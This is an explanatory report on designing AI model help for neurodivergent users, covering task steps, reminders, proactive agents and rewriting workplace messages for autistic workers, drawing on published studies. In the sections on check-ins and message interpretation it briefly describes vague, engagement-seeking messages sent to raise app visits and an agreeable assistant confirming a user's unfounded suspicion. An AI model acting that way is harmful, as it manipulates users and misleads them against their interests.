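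Smaller steps are not always better, because every extra step gives the man another place to stop. Suppose he has a 95% chance of finishing each step and going on to the next. He would get through five steps about 77% of the time, but through 25 only about 28%. Splitting each of five large steps into five small ones would therefore help only if he had less than a 77% chance of finishing each large one. These numbers are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty.

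The first step should therefore be small enough to do now, and later ones can be larger. *Supporting Productivity Skill Development in College Students through Social Robot Coaching* (2025) describes a robot coach whose instructions are to take one step at a time, wait for the student's answer, use no more than 50 words, and have the student commit to a first task and a starting time. NDBench, the set of tests in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, includes an instruction to begin with the easiest step. That works if the easiest step is one that moves the task forward, such as finding last year's tax return rather than labelling a new folder.

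None of these studies compared showing one step with showing the whole plan, so the user should choose.

### Plans that name a cue

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a cue, as in "If I have finished breakfast, then I will open the box of papers." It is thought to work by bringing the action to mind when the cue appears. *The Best Laid Plans* notes that such a plan helps people start something they already intend to do but does not make them want to do it. It therefore suits someone who intends to file a tax return but has trouble starting.

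Research on if-then plans for ADHD has mostly tested them with children. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes an experiment in which children with a form of ADHD played a computer game. They could press a button when a red picture appeared and earn one point, or wait up to a minute for a blue picture worth three. Some heard only the rules, some also set a goal of earning as many points as possible, and some added the plan "Whenever a red picture appears, then I will wait for the blue one." Caterina Gawrilow and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in 2011 that the if-then plan helped children wait.

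A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found stronger effects in clinical groups, made up almost entirely of children with ADHD. This difference appeared when the researchers left out a few unusually influential results, so it is less certain than their finding that younger children benefit more. Both sources make if-then plans worth offering to adults, but a study task such as waiting for a blue picture is very different from an everyday task such as opening a box of tax papers.

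In the planner data, users completed 49.9% of the tasks they set for a particular time and 23.1% of those they set only for a day. This fits the theory, but people also give times to things like dentist appointments, which they would attend anyway. An assistant can still ask "When will you look for it?" and turn the answer into a plan. If the man says "after dinner", it shouldn't press him for a time.

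### Time limits and estimates

Users of the Structured app marked 77.6% of timed tasks complete later than planned, typically by an hour. Some may have finished on time and ticked the task off later, but the figure suggests that optimistic schedules are common in the general population too.

An assistant may be no better at estimating how long a task will take. It can't see the box, so "finding last year's return takes ten minutes" is a guess, and a man who is still searching after half an hour may blame himself. A time limit such as "look for ten minutes, then stop" avoids this because it isn't a prediction, and it tells him when to ask for help. For the whole job, a rough range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If he wants, the assistant could also record how long each stage took and use that to estimate next year's times.

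### Wording and layout

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the main accessibility standard for websites, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Its separate advice on designing for people who have difficulty with memory, attention, reading or language is in *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021), which recommends literal language, short text, white space and a separate line for each instruction, among other things. Websites can conform to WCAG without following this advice. An earlier draft, *Design Guide* (2020), explains that the advice covers barriers that W3C could not include in the standard.

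Applied to a chat answer, the advice would replace "Once you've dug out last year's return, jot down your income" with two lines:

1. Find last year's return.
2. Write down the total income shown on it.

The advice is useful but does not show how much each change helps, though research on dyslexia gives some idea. In *Extra-large letter spacing improves reading in dyslexia* (2012), Marco Zorzi and colleagues tested 74 Italian and French children with dyslexia, who read faster and made fewer mistakes when the letters were further apart. The app usually controls letter spacing, so the language model usually cannot provide this by changing its wording.

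The model is responsible for how its answers are worded. In *Simplify or Help?* (2013), Luz Rello and colleagues compared ways of making text easier for 96 readers, 47 of them with dyslexia. The dyslexic readers found text more readable and comprehensible when they could ask for simpler synonyms of difficult words. These were the readers' own ratings, but they support letting people ask for help with a word and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A dyslexic lawyer, for example, may need the exact legal term and an explanation of it. The study did not test short paragraphs or bullet points, the changes people most often recommend.

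The evidence for literal wording is also mixed. A 2018 meta-analysis by Tamar Kalandadze and colleagues found that autistic people understood figurative language less well on average than non-autistic people, but the gap was smaller when the groups had similar language skills. Many autistic people therefore have no trouble with metaphors. Literal wording is still a sensible default for instructions, and an assistant can use metaphors in conversation.

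Headings help readers find their place in a long answer, but they don't tell readers what to do. The heading "Records to gather" in the man's original answer only gave him a topic, whereas "Find last year's return" would have given him a step to take.

### When needs conflict

One person may want both detail and brevity. For example, a user who wants a single action may also worry that the assistant is hiding something important. The assistant can give the action first, list the remaining stages in one line and offer the details on request. This takes less reading than a full guide and still shows the user how much is left.

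Novelty and routine are harder to combine. Some members of the ADHD forum described methods that helped once and failed the second time, and one forgot a planner after about two weeks. Others need things to stay the same, and a person with both autism and ADHD may want both. A study of robot dogs that Dodd describes similarly found that people who crave spontaneity may not respond well to a robot's predictable behaviour. One option, apparently untested, is for an assistant to keep the layout fixed, with the next action always at the top, but vary how the person does it. The person might race a timer one day and ring a friend while sorting papers another day.

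People with the same diagnosis can also want opposite things. Liu and colleagues cite a study of a video tool for people with ADHD in which background music helped some participants and distracted others. Tether 2.0 asks about goals and scope before it writes a checklist, which may suit an engineer with a vague assignment but would stop someone whose mind goes blank when questioned. This is another reason for an assistant to give a first step before asking anything.

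### Three answers to the late tax return

The default answer followed the topics in a tax guide rather than the order in which the man would act. He had to turn each topic into actions before he could choose which one to take.

Suppose he asks for smaller steps and the assistant gives him 25. The list begins "1. Stand up. 2. Go to where you keep your papers. 3. Take out the box. 4. Put the box on a table." Step 14 is "Gather any missing documents." The assistant has broken down the actions that are easy to describe but not the hard one. He doesn't need instructions to stand up, and the missing documents may be why the return is seven months late. The list also has more items than the set of choices he couldn't get through the first time.

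A better answer might read:

> You can still file this return. Penalties may keep growing while it is late, so it is worth starting today. The first step is to spend ten minutes looking for last year's return, first in your email and then in your papers. It will help show which records you need this year. If you don't find it, you can stop and tell me, as there are other ways to get the information. The next steps are to gather your records, fill in the form and send it. If you want the details now, you can say "plan".

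This answer gives him one action, which he can do without deciding anything else. It mentions the penalty but leaves the calculation until he has some figures. The time limit keeps a failed search from using up the evening, and the third paragraph lets him continue if he can't find the return. The last line shows him that the job has three more stages.

If he says he has found it, the assistant can ask him to list the kinds of income it shows, then tell him which records he needs for each. If he says he is too tired, it can help him choose a cue for tomorrow. The woman with ADHD who wants to see the whole job first should get the plan straight away, with the ten-minute search marked as the first step.

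### Signs that a plan is not helping

The clearest warning sign is a plan that keeps growing while nothing gets done. Planning feels like progress, and an assistant will produce another version whenever someone asks. One member of the ADHD forum started a paper journal to get away from a smartphone, then spent a morning researching how to keep one. If the man has asked for three revised plans and hasn't mentioned finishing a step, the assistant could point this out once and offer a single action. He may have a good reason for the changes, so the assistant should still revise the plan if he wants. It should be just as wary of plans that begin with choosing an app or colour-coding a folder.

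Another sign is a tone suited to children. Short steps don't require exclamation marks, gold stars or praise such as "Great job finding the folder!" An adult who struggles to start a tax return may run a department at work. Some people do like encouragement. The engineer who tried Tether 2.0 said its positive notifications pushed him back to work, and a forum member used a timer message telling them they deserved a break. An assistant should therefore use a plain tone by default and let users ask for more praise.

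Feedback can also discourage users by showing them what they failed to do. More than half of the forum posts described emotional consequences such as guilt or exhaustion, and one member complained that a focus timer "mostly just highlights how much time I wasted". A checklist showing 3 of 25 steps complete and the rest overdue in red could easily have the same effect. If the man comes back after two weeks, the assistant should show him the next step without mentioning how many days he missed.

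## Setting up reminders and follow-up

Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way to work or taking a tablet at eight. The man with the late tax return needs it if he plans to look for last year's return after dinner. Problems with prospective memory are common after brain damage. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, a 2025 review of stroke research, reports that 41% of stroke survivors have them.

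### What a reminder can fix

For the man's plan to work, he has to form the intention, keep it while he cooks and eats, notice that dinner is over, recall what he meant to do, and then get up and do it. With a reminder, he doesn't have to notice the right moment or recall the task on his own. This helps most with tasks that have to be done at a set time, because nothing else in a kitchen signals that it's eight o'clock. A reminder can't help if he forgets to set it, and it may not help much with getting up.

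Many people with ADHD get stuck at that last stage. Some forum members in Liu and colleagues' study scrolled with a deadline in mind. An alarm would have reminded them of a deadline they already knew about, on the device that was distracting them.

An assistant can therefore ask what happened last time. If the man says he forgot about the return, a reminder suits the problem. If he saw the alarm and carried on watching television, he will probably ignore a second alarm too, and may do better with a smaller task or an earlier hour. The reminder can also include the first step, such as "Search your email for last year's return for ten minutes" instead of "Taxes!"

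### Paged reminders after brain injury

The best-known trial of reminders used NeuroPage, a service that sends messages to a pager at prearranged times. Staff enter the messages, so the user has very little to learn. *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2001) tested it with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had trouble with memory, planning, attention or organisation. After a two-week baseline, one group carried the pager for seven weeks while the other waited, and then the groups swapped. This crossover design compares each person with and without the pager, and the staggered start helps separate the pager's effect from ordinary recovery.

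More than 80% of those who completed the 16 weeks did significantly better with the pager than at baseline on everyday tasks such as taking medicine and keeping appointments. The figure excludes people who dropped out, some of whom may have found the pager a nuisance.

Seven weeks after they gave the pager back, most of those who improved were still doing better than at baseline. The messages may have helped them build routines that no longer needed a prompt. But in 2008 Jessica Fish and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that people with head injuries tended to keep their gains, while people who had had strokes slipped back. So a good result with reminders is not enough reason to withdraw them.

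Most participants had a head injury or a stroke, and only a few had developmental learning difficulties. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* questions how well the result applies to dementia, since few participants had it. The result is at least as hard to apply to ADHD. A person with a severe head injury may forget an intention completely, while a person with ADHD may remember it at the wrong moment, or remember it and not start. The trial is good evidence that a timely message can help people do tasks they would otherwise forget, but it doesn't show how often forgetting is the problem for someone with ADHD.

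Emslie, Wilson and colleagues (2006) report that twelve of the participants in the trial were children aged 8 to 16, who chose the tasks they wanted reminders for. Letting children choose is a sensible feature to copy, though the trial did not compare it with having an adult choose.

Regular messages might help people even without reminding them of anything, because somebody seems to be paying attention. *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* controlled for this by sending texts in both conditions but including reminders in only one. Participants forgot roughly 9% of the tasks in their diaries when they received reminders and 31% when they didn't. Their ratings of their everyday memory hardly differed, so the reminders seem to have helped with the listed tasks without making people feel that their memory had improved.

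### Handheld devices for autistic workers

*Reducing the Need for Personal Supports Among Workers with Autism* (Gentry, Kriner and colleagues, 2014) studied 50 autistic adults in Virginia who were starting paid jobs, mostly in cleaning, shops and food service. Each had a job coach to help them settle in. An occupational therapist gave 26 of them an iPod Touch in their first week, chose apps to suit each worker and trained them to use it. The other 24 worked without the device for 12 weeks and then received the same help.

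Over those 12 weeks, workers with the device needed an average of 47.6 hours of coaching, compared with 79.4 for those without it. The two groups' work ratings did not differ significantly. Gentry and colleagues estimate that the state agency saved $379 per worker over the period, after paying for the device and about nine hours of the therapist's time.

Every worker used a reminder app, and the researchers suggest that some autistic workers may need at least six alarms a day to move from task to task. But many also used checklists, pictures or videos, and all of them had the therapist's help. The trial therefore supports the combination, and reminders without the training might help much less.

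The coaches also knew who had a device, and they decided how long to spend with each worker. Some may have spent less time with workers who had one because they expected the device to take over, though the researchers think this unlikely. The second half of the trial raises another doubt, because both groups then had the device, yet the group that got it late received about 36 hours of coaching per person, compared with about 19 for the other group. An early start may have lasting benefits, or the late group may have needed more coaching all along. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for rated support needs, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

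Fourteen of the workers in the trial were selectively non-verbal and two did not speak, and studies of forum posts tend to miss such people. The trial is also dated, since only six of the people who enrolled had ever owned or used a smartphone, tablet or similar device. Most people who use an AI assistant today already have alarms on their phones, so the assistant has to improve on those.

### Reminders for adults with ADHD

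The research on adults with ADHD is thinner. In a Swedish trial published in 2015, Birger Moëll and colleagues randomly assigned 57 adults with ADHD or similar difficulties to a waiting list or a six-week online course in organising daily life with smartphone apps. People who took the course reported much less inattention than those who waited. A third of them improved by a clinically meaningful amount, and nobody on the waiting list did. However, those who took the course also had a coach, and participants rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in.

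In a 2019 study by Joseph Biederman and colleagues, 68% of adults who received text messages while taking stimulant medicine for ADHD refilled their prescriptions on time, compared with 34% of similar patients in medical records. The researchers did not assign people at random, so those who agreed to receive texts may already have been more determined to take their medicine. A refill also doesn't show that the person took the tablets.

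Neither study separates the effect of the reminders from the effect of the teaching and encouragement around them. Nobody seems to have run a large trial of phone reminders alone for adults with ADHD, so a company can't promise these users the benefit that NeuroPage had for people with brain injuries.

Getting people set up with a reminder app can be a problem. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) randomised 29 adults with brain injuries and memory difficulties to one of two phone reminder apps, but only 21 attended a session to learn their app. An assistant that sets a reminder from one spoken sentence could avoid some of this dropout.

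### Why people stop using their devices

In 1993, Betsy Phillips and Hongxin Zhao published a survey of 227 American adults with various disabilities, who had abandoned 29% of their assistive devices. People were more likely to give up a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it worked badly, if their needs had changed, or if it had been easy to get. The survey is old and covered mostly physical equipment such as mobility aids, but it gives a reason to worry that people will also abandon phone reminders, which are very easy to get.

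Some people reject an aid because of how it looks to others. *Google Calendar*, a study of one man with severe memory problems after a brain injury, reports that he found other memory aids unacceptable because they might be stigmatising. He used an ordinary calendar and a mobile phone instead. A reminder reading "ADHD medication: 8 a.m." on a lock screen in an open-plan office could raise the same objection, whereas "morning tablet" would remind the user without revealing the diagnosis.

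Small practical faults matter too. In *Implementing neuropsychological rehabilitation following severe traumatic brain injury*, a case report, the patient's planner app was too quiet, so in the seventh session the therapists switched to a calendar with louder alerts. The patient also practised responding to them. An autistic user who is sensitive to noise might need a vibration instead of a sound. In both cases somebody has to ask whether the reminder is working, because a user who finds it useless may start swiping it away.

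### Choices for each reminder

Suppose the man also takes a tablet for ADHD every morning. He and the assistant could set up his two reminders differently.

| Choice | Morning tablet | Last year's return |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | He asks for it | The assistant offers and he accepts |
| Timing | 8 a.m., when he makes coffee | Tuesday, after dinner |
| Wording | "Have you had your morning tablet?" | "Search your email for last year's return for ten minutes." |
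| Repetition | Once, after 20 minutes, if he has not answered | None that evening |
| Snooze | 10 or 30 minutes | Another day that he picks |
| Another person | His sister, after two days without an answer | Nobody |
| Review date | In three months, or if his prescription changes | When he finds the return |

A reminder works best when he can act on it. At 8 a.m. he is standing near the tablets, but an alert at 8.40 would reach him on a bus. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at a set time and others that start when something happens in a connected app, such as a message arriving. An email from the tax office could therefore prompt a reminder the day it arrives. Users can edit, pause or delete these tasks, and they should also be able to stop them by typing "stop asking me about this".

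A snooze button should make the user choose a new time. If they can dismiss the alert without choosing one, they have to remember the task unaided, which is the problem the reminder was meant to solve. Offering two or three times as buttons is enough, since a user who has to type a date may put that off too.

Involving another person is the most delicate choice. In the brain injury case report, the patient's partner helped set up medicine reminders, and many people would welcome that. But a message to a sister reveals a missed dose, and perhaps a diagnosis, and can turn her into a supervisor. The man should name her himself, decide what she hears and when, and be able to remove her without explaining why. She should also agree to the role. It is harder to decide how far an assistant should keep pressing him when he no longer wants to do the task than to decide how often it should repeat an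 alert.

Reviewing a reminder can be quick. If a user has set one for taking a tablet, the assistant could ask after three months whether to keep, change or stop it. He could then mention that he now takes the tablet at lunch, before he gets used to ignoring the alert.

### When a reminder is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to send a reminder if

chance of forgetting × chance the reminder helps × cost of missing the task > cost of the interruption

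The second probability is that the reminder gets him to do a task he would otherwise have forgotten. The table covers the tablet and a minor chore, watering a hardy plant. All the figures are invented for illustration, and losses are measured in minutes.

| | Morning tablet | Watering the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of forgetting | 20% | 50% |
| Chance the reminder helps | 60% | 40% |
| Cost of missing it | 120 minutes | 5 minutes |
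| Expected benefit of a reminder | 14.4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost of the interruption | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Send it? | Yes | No |

The user is more likely to forget the plant, but forgetting it hardly matters, so the assistant could put it on a list he already checks. Missing a dose of some medicines is dangerous, and that danger would then matter more than any other factor in deciding how to remind him.

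An interruption is more disruptive at some moments than others. If the man has finally settled into his work and would need 30 minutes to get back to it after an alert, a reminder worth 14.4 minutes should wait for a break, as long as the tablet can be taken later. Unimportant alerts also make important ones less effective. If he began ignoring his phone because of a dozen reminders about chores, and the tablet reminder then helped only 45% of the time, its value would fall to 10.8 minutes.

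The same calculation can test a second alert. With these figures, he still misses the tablet on 8 mornings in 100 after the first alert. Suppose he confirms four out of five of the tablets he takes. On about 18 mornings he will have taken the tablet without confirming it, so when the assistant receives no confirmation, there is about a 30% chance that he has missed it. If a second alert would help on 30% of those missed mornings, it is worth about 11 minutes and passes the test. But on the other 70% of mornings without a confirmation, he has already taken his tablet. A message telling him to take it could lead him to take two, so the wording in the first table is a question.

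Nobody will know these numbers precisely. The user can sort tasks into "must not miss" and "nice to do", and the assistant can note which alerts he acts on. But he should be the one to estimate how much missing a task matters. The assistant would be paternalistic if it decided his exercise mattered more than he thought and sent reminders on that basis.

The rule also compares a reminder only with no reminder. A reminder about the tax return would pass easily because a growing penalty is expensive, even if he hardly ever forgets the return and the alert rarely gets him started. Offering him a ten-minute step, or help with the missing papers, might help him far more.

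### Assistants that start the conversation

All these reminders depend on someone remembering to set them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) acknowledges a related problem, saying that waiting for questions "always puts the burden on you for the next step". Pulse researches topics for users and sends them updates.

Two more ambitious products followed in September 2026. Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and make purchases. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back to them when something changes or it needs approval. It can also make suggestions unprompted, using details the user mentioned only once. Users can customise how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

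OpenAI's agents, called dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Between conversations it can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks, but this background research is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). On October 28, OpenAI began letting dots send some American subscribers unprompted texts with updates that "may be relevant" (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*). Dots started on the more expensive plans, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Plus at no extra charge on December 2 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

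One early tester's dot, an always-on OpenAI agent, noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes the story from OpenAI's launch announcement, so it was chosen to promote the product and may not be typical. Unlike an ordinary alarm, the dot brought the task to his attention without a reminder being set, and it also did most of the work. That help with the work may matter more than the reminder to someone who knows about an invoice but can't face writing it.

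Asking for approval before sensitive actions is a sensible safeguard, and both companies do it, but it can leave a user with a queue of finished drafts to check. A man who doesn't open his post may not open the drafts either, so the assistant should show him one at a time, starting with the most urgent.

Some people will not want reminders or follow-up from an assistant. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) recalled Clippy, the paperclip that interrupted users of Microsoft Office, and warned that Pulse could lead people to share more personal details. An agent that reads someone's email and calendar could also guess a diagnosis from them. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Men Shu asked for proactive reminders with quiet hours, a choice of topics, limits on frequency and an off switch. These are good defaults for everyone, and especially important for people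 who lose their place when interrupted.

### Check-ins and messages meant to increase use

Suppose the man asks his assistant on Tuesday to check on Thursday whether he found last year's return. On Thursday it writes, "Did you find last year's return? Yes, no, or stop asking." He asked for the message, it concerns his task, and he can answer it in a word or two. If he says yes, the assistant doesn't need to write again unless he wants help with the next stage.

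Suppose he never asked, and he gets the message, "I had some thoughts about your taxes. Want to hear them?" He has to open the app to learn anything. Sending this would make sense for a company that wanted more visits, whether or not he filed the return.

Many real messages fall between these two. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes a promotional example in which the agent offers to order Halloween costumes without being asked. A parent who forgets the costumes until October 30 every year might be delighted. But the offer also leads to a purchase through Meta's product, and the parent can't tell from the wording whether it was sent to help them or to get them to use the product. Meta says it does not share conversations with its advertising systems, which removes one motive, but it still wants people to use Muse.

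What a company measures can determine much of how its assistant writes reminders. If it judges check-ins by how many people open the app, it will favour a vague message about taxes over a clear one, because a clear reminder often works without the user opening the app. A user might read "Search your email for last year's return", close the notification and do it, but a company that counts only visits would record that as a failure.

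If the man doesn't answer two messages from a check-in he requested, the assistant should ask once whether he wants to change the time, change the task or stop. If he doesn't answer that either, it should stop messaging him and leave the task where he can find it. An app designed to increase use has a reason to do the opposite and write more often when someone drifts away.

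## Helping users write and interpret messages

Neurodivergent users ask assistants to explain what other people may have meant in a message, and to rewrite their own drafts so that readers are more likely to understand what they intended. Rewriting is the safer task, because the assistant can ask the user what a draft was supposed to say but can't ask a manager what they meant by "let's revisit this".

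### Autistic workers compare GPT-4 with a person

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, autistic users preferred GPT-4, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, to a human adviser posing as a chatbot. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 autistic adults with work experience, nine of them women. In a 90-minute online session, each participant described communication problems they had had at work and asked GPT-4 and the adviser about them. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to give short, conversational answers. The adviser was a graduate student, disguised so that participants could criticise the answers without worrying about offending anyone. Participants had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each and rated every conversation from 1 to 7.

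| Average rating | GPT-4 | Graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understood me | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would use again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependable | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. Its answers to the first six were longer than the student's and arrived slightly sooner, so for the last five the researchers slowed it down and kept its answers to a similar length. Those five preferred it by an even wider margin, so speed and length don't fully explain the preference. Participants liked the numbered lists and the privacy, and some liked being able to ask without being judged. Most of these qualities concern how the advice was delivered, not whether it was sound. Five participants said they had nobody to rely on for this sort of help, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions had hurt her.

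A counsellor who prepares neurodivergent people for work then spent two and a half hours reading the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "perfect". But she thought many autistic people would not know how to act on the advice to "be approachable". Carnegie Mellon University also describes a user who asked how to make friends and was told to walk up to people and start talking. GPT-4 also tended to write as if difficult conversations would go well, which could leave someone unprepared if their supervisor refused a request for an adjustment. The counsellor found the student's answers satisfactory, although participants had rated them lower.

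Nobody in the study tried the advice at work, so neither the ratings nor the counsellor's objections show whether it would have helped. The study also relied on one student and one counsellor. A more experienced adviser might have done better than the student, and another counsellor might have been less worried.

Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It then gave them less advice that would require masking, such as making eye contact, but still gave some. In the later audit by Wohn and colleagues, disclosing autism led newer models to recommend avoidance instead, and one interviewee summed up the advice as "Hold back, blend in, conceal". Haroon and Dogar's *TwIPS* (2024) builds help with messages into a texting app, using a language model. Autistic users found it a convenient way to clarify messages and reflect on their own wording.

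### Explaining an unclear message

All 11 workers in Jang and colleagues' study had trouble getting instructions clear enough to act on, and coworkers judged them for asking. One said that asking for specifics "comes off as if I don't know what I'm doing". *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem from the accounts of 11 relatives and support professionals of autistic workers and workers with intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). Employers typically spelled out an expectation only after the worker had guessed wrong. The tools these caregivers proposed included one that would turn unclear feedback into something the worker could act on.

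Suppose a manager writes, "It might be worth another look at the introduction before Thursday." This could be an instruction with a deadline or a suggestion the worker is free to ignore. The assistant can say that it is probably an instruction, since the manager named a day, but that the wording is ambiguous. It can then draft a reply such as "I'll revise the introduction and send it on Wednesday. Is there anything in particular you want changed?" This reply works under either reading, and the worker doesn't have to admit to being confused.

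Interpreting a message is riskier when the user already suspects bad intent. One autistic poster in Ma and colleagues' collection used ChatGPT to detect subtle gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own judgment). An assistant that tends to agree with its user, and has seen only one side of the exchange, could confirm a suspicion based on three ambiguous lines. The assistant should point to the words that support each reading and say what other information would help, such as whether the sender writes to everyone this way.

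Curry and colleagues also warn that a tool that helps workers understand their workplace can let employers watch them more closely. If an employer supplies the assistant and can read its logs, a list of every message an employee found confusing might turn up in a performance review. The safest rule is to keep those conversations private to the employee.

### The double empathy problem

Much autism research has treated misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people as the result of an autistic deficit. The British sociologist Damian Milton challenged this view in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), where he described a "double empathy problem", in which people with very different ways of experiencing the world have trouble understanding each other. By Milton's account, a manager who takes a plain question as rudeness has misunderstood just as much as an employee who misses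 a hint. Milton drew on his own experience, anecdotes and a little qualitative data, as *Do you feel me?* notes, so later researchers had to test the idea.

The best-known test resembles the game of Telephone. One person hears a story and retells it to the next, who does the same, and researchers count how many details survive. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 people in chains of eight. Autistic chains kept about as much detail as non-autistic ones, but chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost detail faster, and the people in them reported less rapport. One would expect this pattern if the mismatch between the two groups caused the communication problems.

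A much larger replication, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same pattern. The researchers tested 311 people at three universities in Britain and the United States, following a plan that a journal had accepted in advance. Each chain of up to six people passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. Mixed chains did as well on both as autistic and non-autistic chains. The factual results were about 125 times more likely under a statistical model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, and the fictional results were about eight times more likely. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, which the researchers had not predicted.

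People in non-autistic chains reported the most rapport, while autistic and mixed chains differed by less than three points on a 500-point scale, so rapport did not follow the expected pattern either. Listeners reported somewhat more rapport when they knew their partner's diagnosis.

In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), each person in a chain showed the next how to twist a puzzle into the shape of a dog. Mixed chains again did no worse. But the sites, dates and ages match those of the larger replication so closely that the participants were almost certainly the same people, which makes this weaker confirmation. More independent evidence comes from *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match*, in which 62 adults worked in pairs to put abstract figures in order. Autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs were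 no more efficient than mixed ones.

The theory better predicts how people feel about each other. Simply Psychology's *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* describes a 2025 study by Sarah Foster and colleagues in which autistic adults felt more rapport in all-autistic groups than in mixed ones, while non-autistic adults felt about the same in both. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025) reports that observers tend to form less favourable first impressions of autistic people. The signals of rapport may also differ. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that eye contact and small responses such as "mm-hm" go with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs, but autistic pairs get on better with less of both.

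In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Livingston and colleagues argue that researchers define the idea poorly, confuse it with other concepts and therefore struggle to derive clear predictions from it. They advise against applying it in clinics and other practical settings until the research improves. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the idea is an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research.

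The evidence that autistic and non-autistic people can misjudge each other is stronger than the evidence that autistic people communicate more accurately among themselves. The chain experiments are also weak evidence about office email, because retelling a story accurately doesn't require anyone to notice a hint or decide whether a short sentence is hostile. An assistant can therefore explain how both people might read a message without assuming that conversations between autistic and non-autistic people usually fail.

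### Masking and mental health

Autistic people who mask more tend to report worse mental health, but this correlation doesn't show why. Masking may exhaust people and make them anxious, or anxious people may mask more because they expect rejection. Bullying at work could also cause both.

*Autism and the double empathy problem* (Mitchell, Sheppard and Cassidy, 2021) proposes that neurotypical people misperceive autistic people and treat them accordingly, which puts autistic people's mental health at risk. If so, this treatment could be the real cause of distress, and masking could be partly a response to it. Crompton and colleagues suggest that masking may help a conversation go well but harm mental health in the long term, though they did not measure this. Studies that measured masking and distress in the same people over several years could help show which tends to come first.

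Even if masking does cause harm, having an assistant do it may not be equally harmful. If the harm comes from constantly monitoring one's own words, an assistant could reduce it by taking over the monitoring. But polished emails could make the harm worse if it comes from believing that people would reject one's real self, because colleagues would have even less of that self to accept. No experiment appears to have distinguished between these two possibilities.

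### The case for and against rewriting

The strongest reason to rewrite a message is that the user asked. A blunt email can lose someone a manager's goodwill, and autistic workers have reason to worry about their jobs. Curry and colleagues cite a study in which nearly a third of 315 autistic adults said an employer had dismissed them at some point, though not necessarily over communication. It is reasonable for an employee who wants to sound conventional at work to save an hour by using an assistant. Refusing to help because masking might be bad for them would be paternalistic.

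The objection to rewriting users' messages is that each successful rewrite can teach them that their own wording was inadequate. This seems to have happened to the autistic poster who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT, and some of the adults Giri and colleagues interviewed also saw AI as a tool for masking. Two workers in Jang and colleagues' study were reluctant to use a chatbot for conflicts because they wanted to be sure their own voice came through. The user's wording may also have been adequate, since an assistant that rewrites every draft may rewrite some that were already fine.

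Readers can also mistake an autistic person's natural writing style for AI output. Jang and colleagues quote a social media exchange in which someone complained that an email lacked warmth and asked to hear from a human. The sender replied, "It's not an AI. I'm just Autistic." Ma and colleagues quote a poster who uses ChatGPT to sound less like an AI. These writers may have to choose between their own plain wording, which readers may take for AI output, and warmer wording written by an AI.

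Neither argument supports a single rule for everyone. An assistant can edit as much as the user wants while explaining the purpose of each change, so that a user who chooses to soften a sentence knows the original wasn't wrong.

### One email at three levels of editing

Suppose an autistic analyst writes this to a colleague and asks her assistant to check it:

> Daniel, the sales figures you sent are wrong. You used last years prices. This is the second time this has happened. I cant finish the report untill you fix it. Send the right ones by Wednesday.

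At the lightest level, the assistant corrects only "last years", "cant" and "untill". It might add, outside the draft, that Daniel could take "This is the second time" as an accusation. If she and Daniel always write to each other like this, she can ignore the comment.

At the middle level, it changes only the sentences that Daniel might misread:

> Daniel, the sales figures you sent use last year's prices. This has happened once before. I can't finish the report until I have the right ones. Please send them by Wednesday.

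This still sounds like her. It now presents the figures, more than Daniel, as the problem, and "please" makes the last line a request. Replacing that line with "Could you possibly send them?" would make it less clear and no more useful.

At the heaviest level, it adopts the usual office style:

> Hi Daniel, thanks for sending the sales figures. They seem to use last year's prices, which happened once before. Could you send me an updated version by Wednesday so I can finish the report? Let me know if that's a problem. Thanks!

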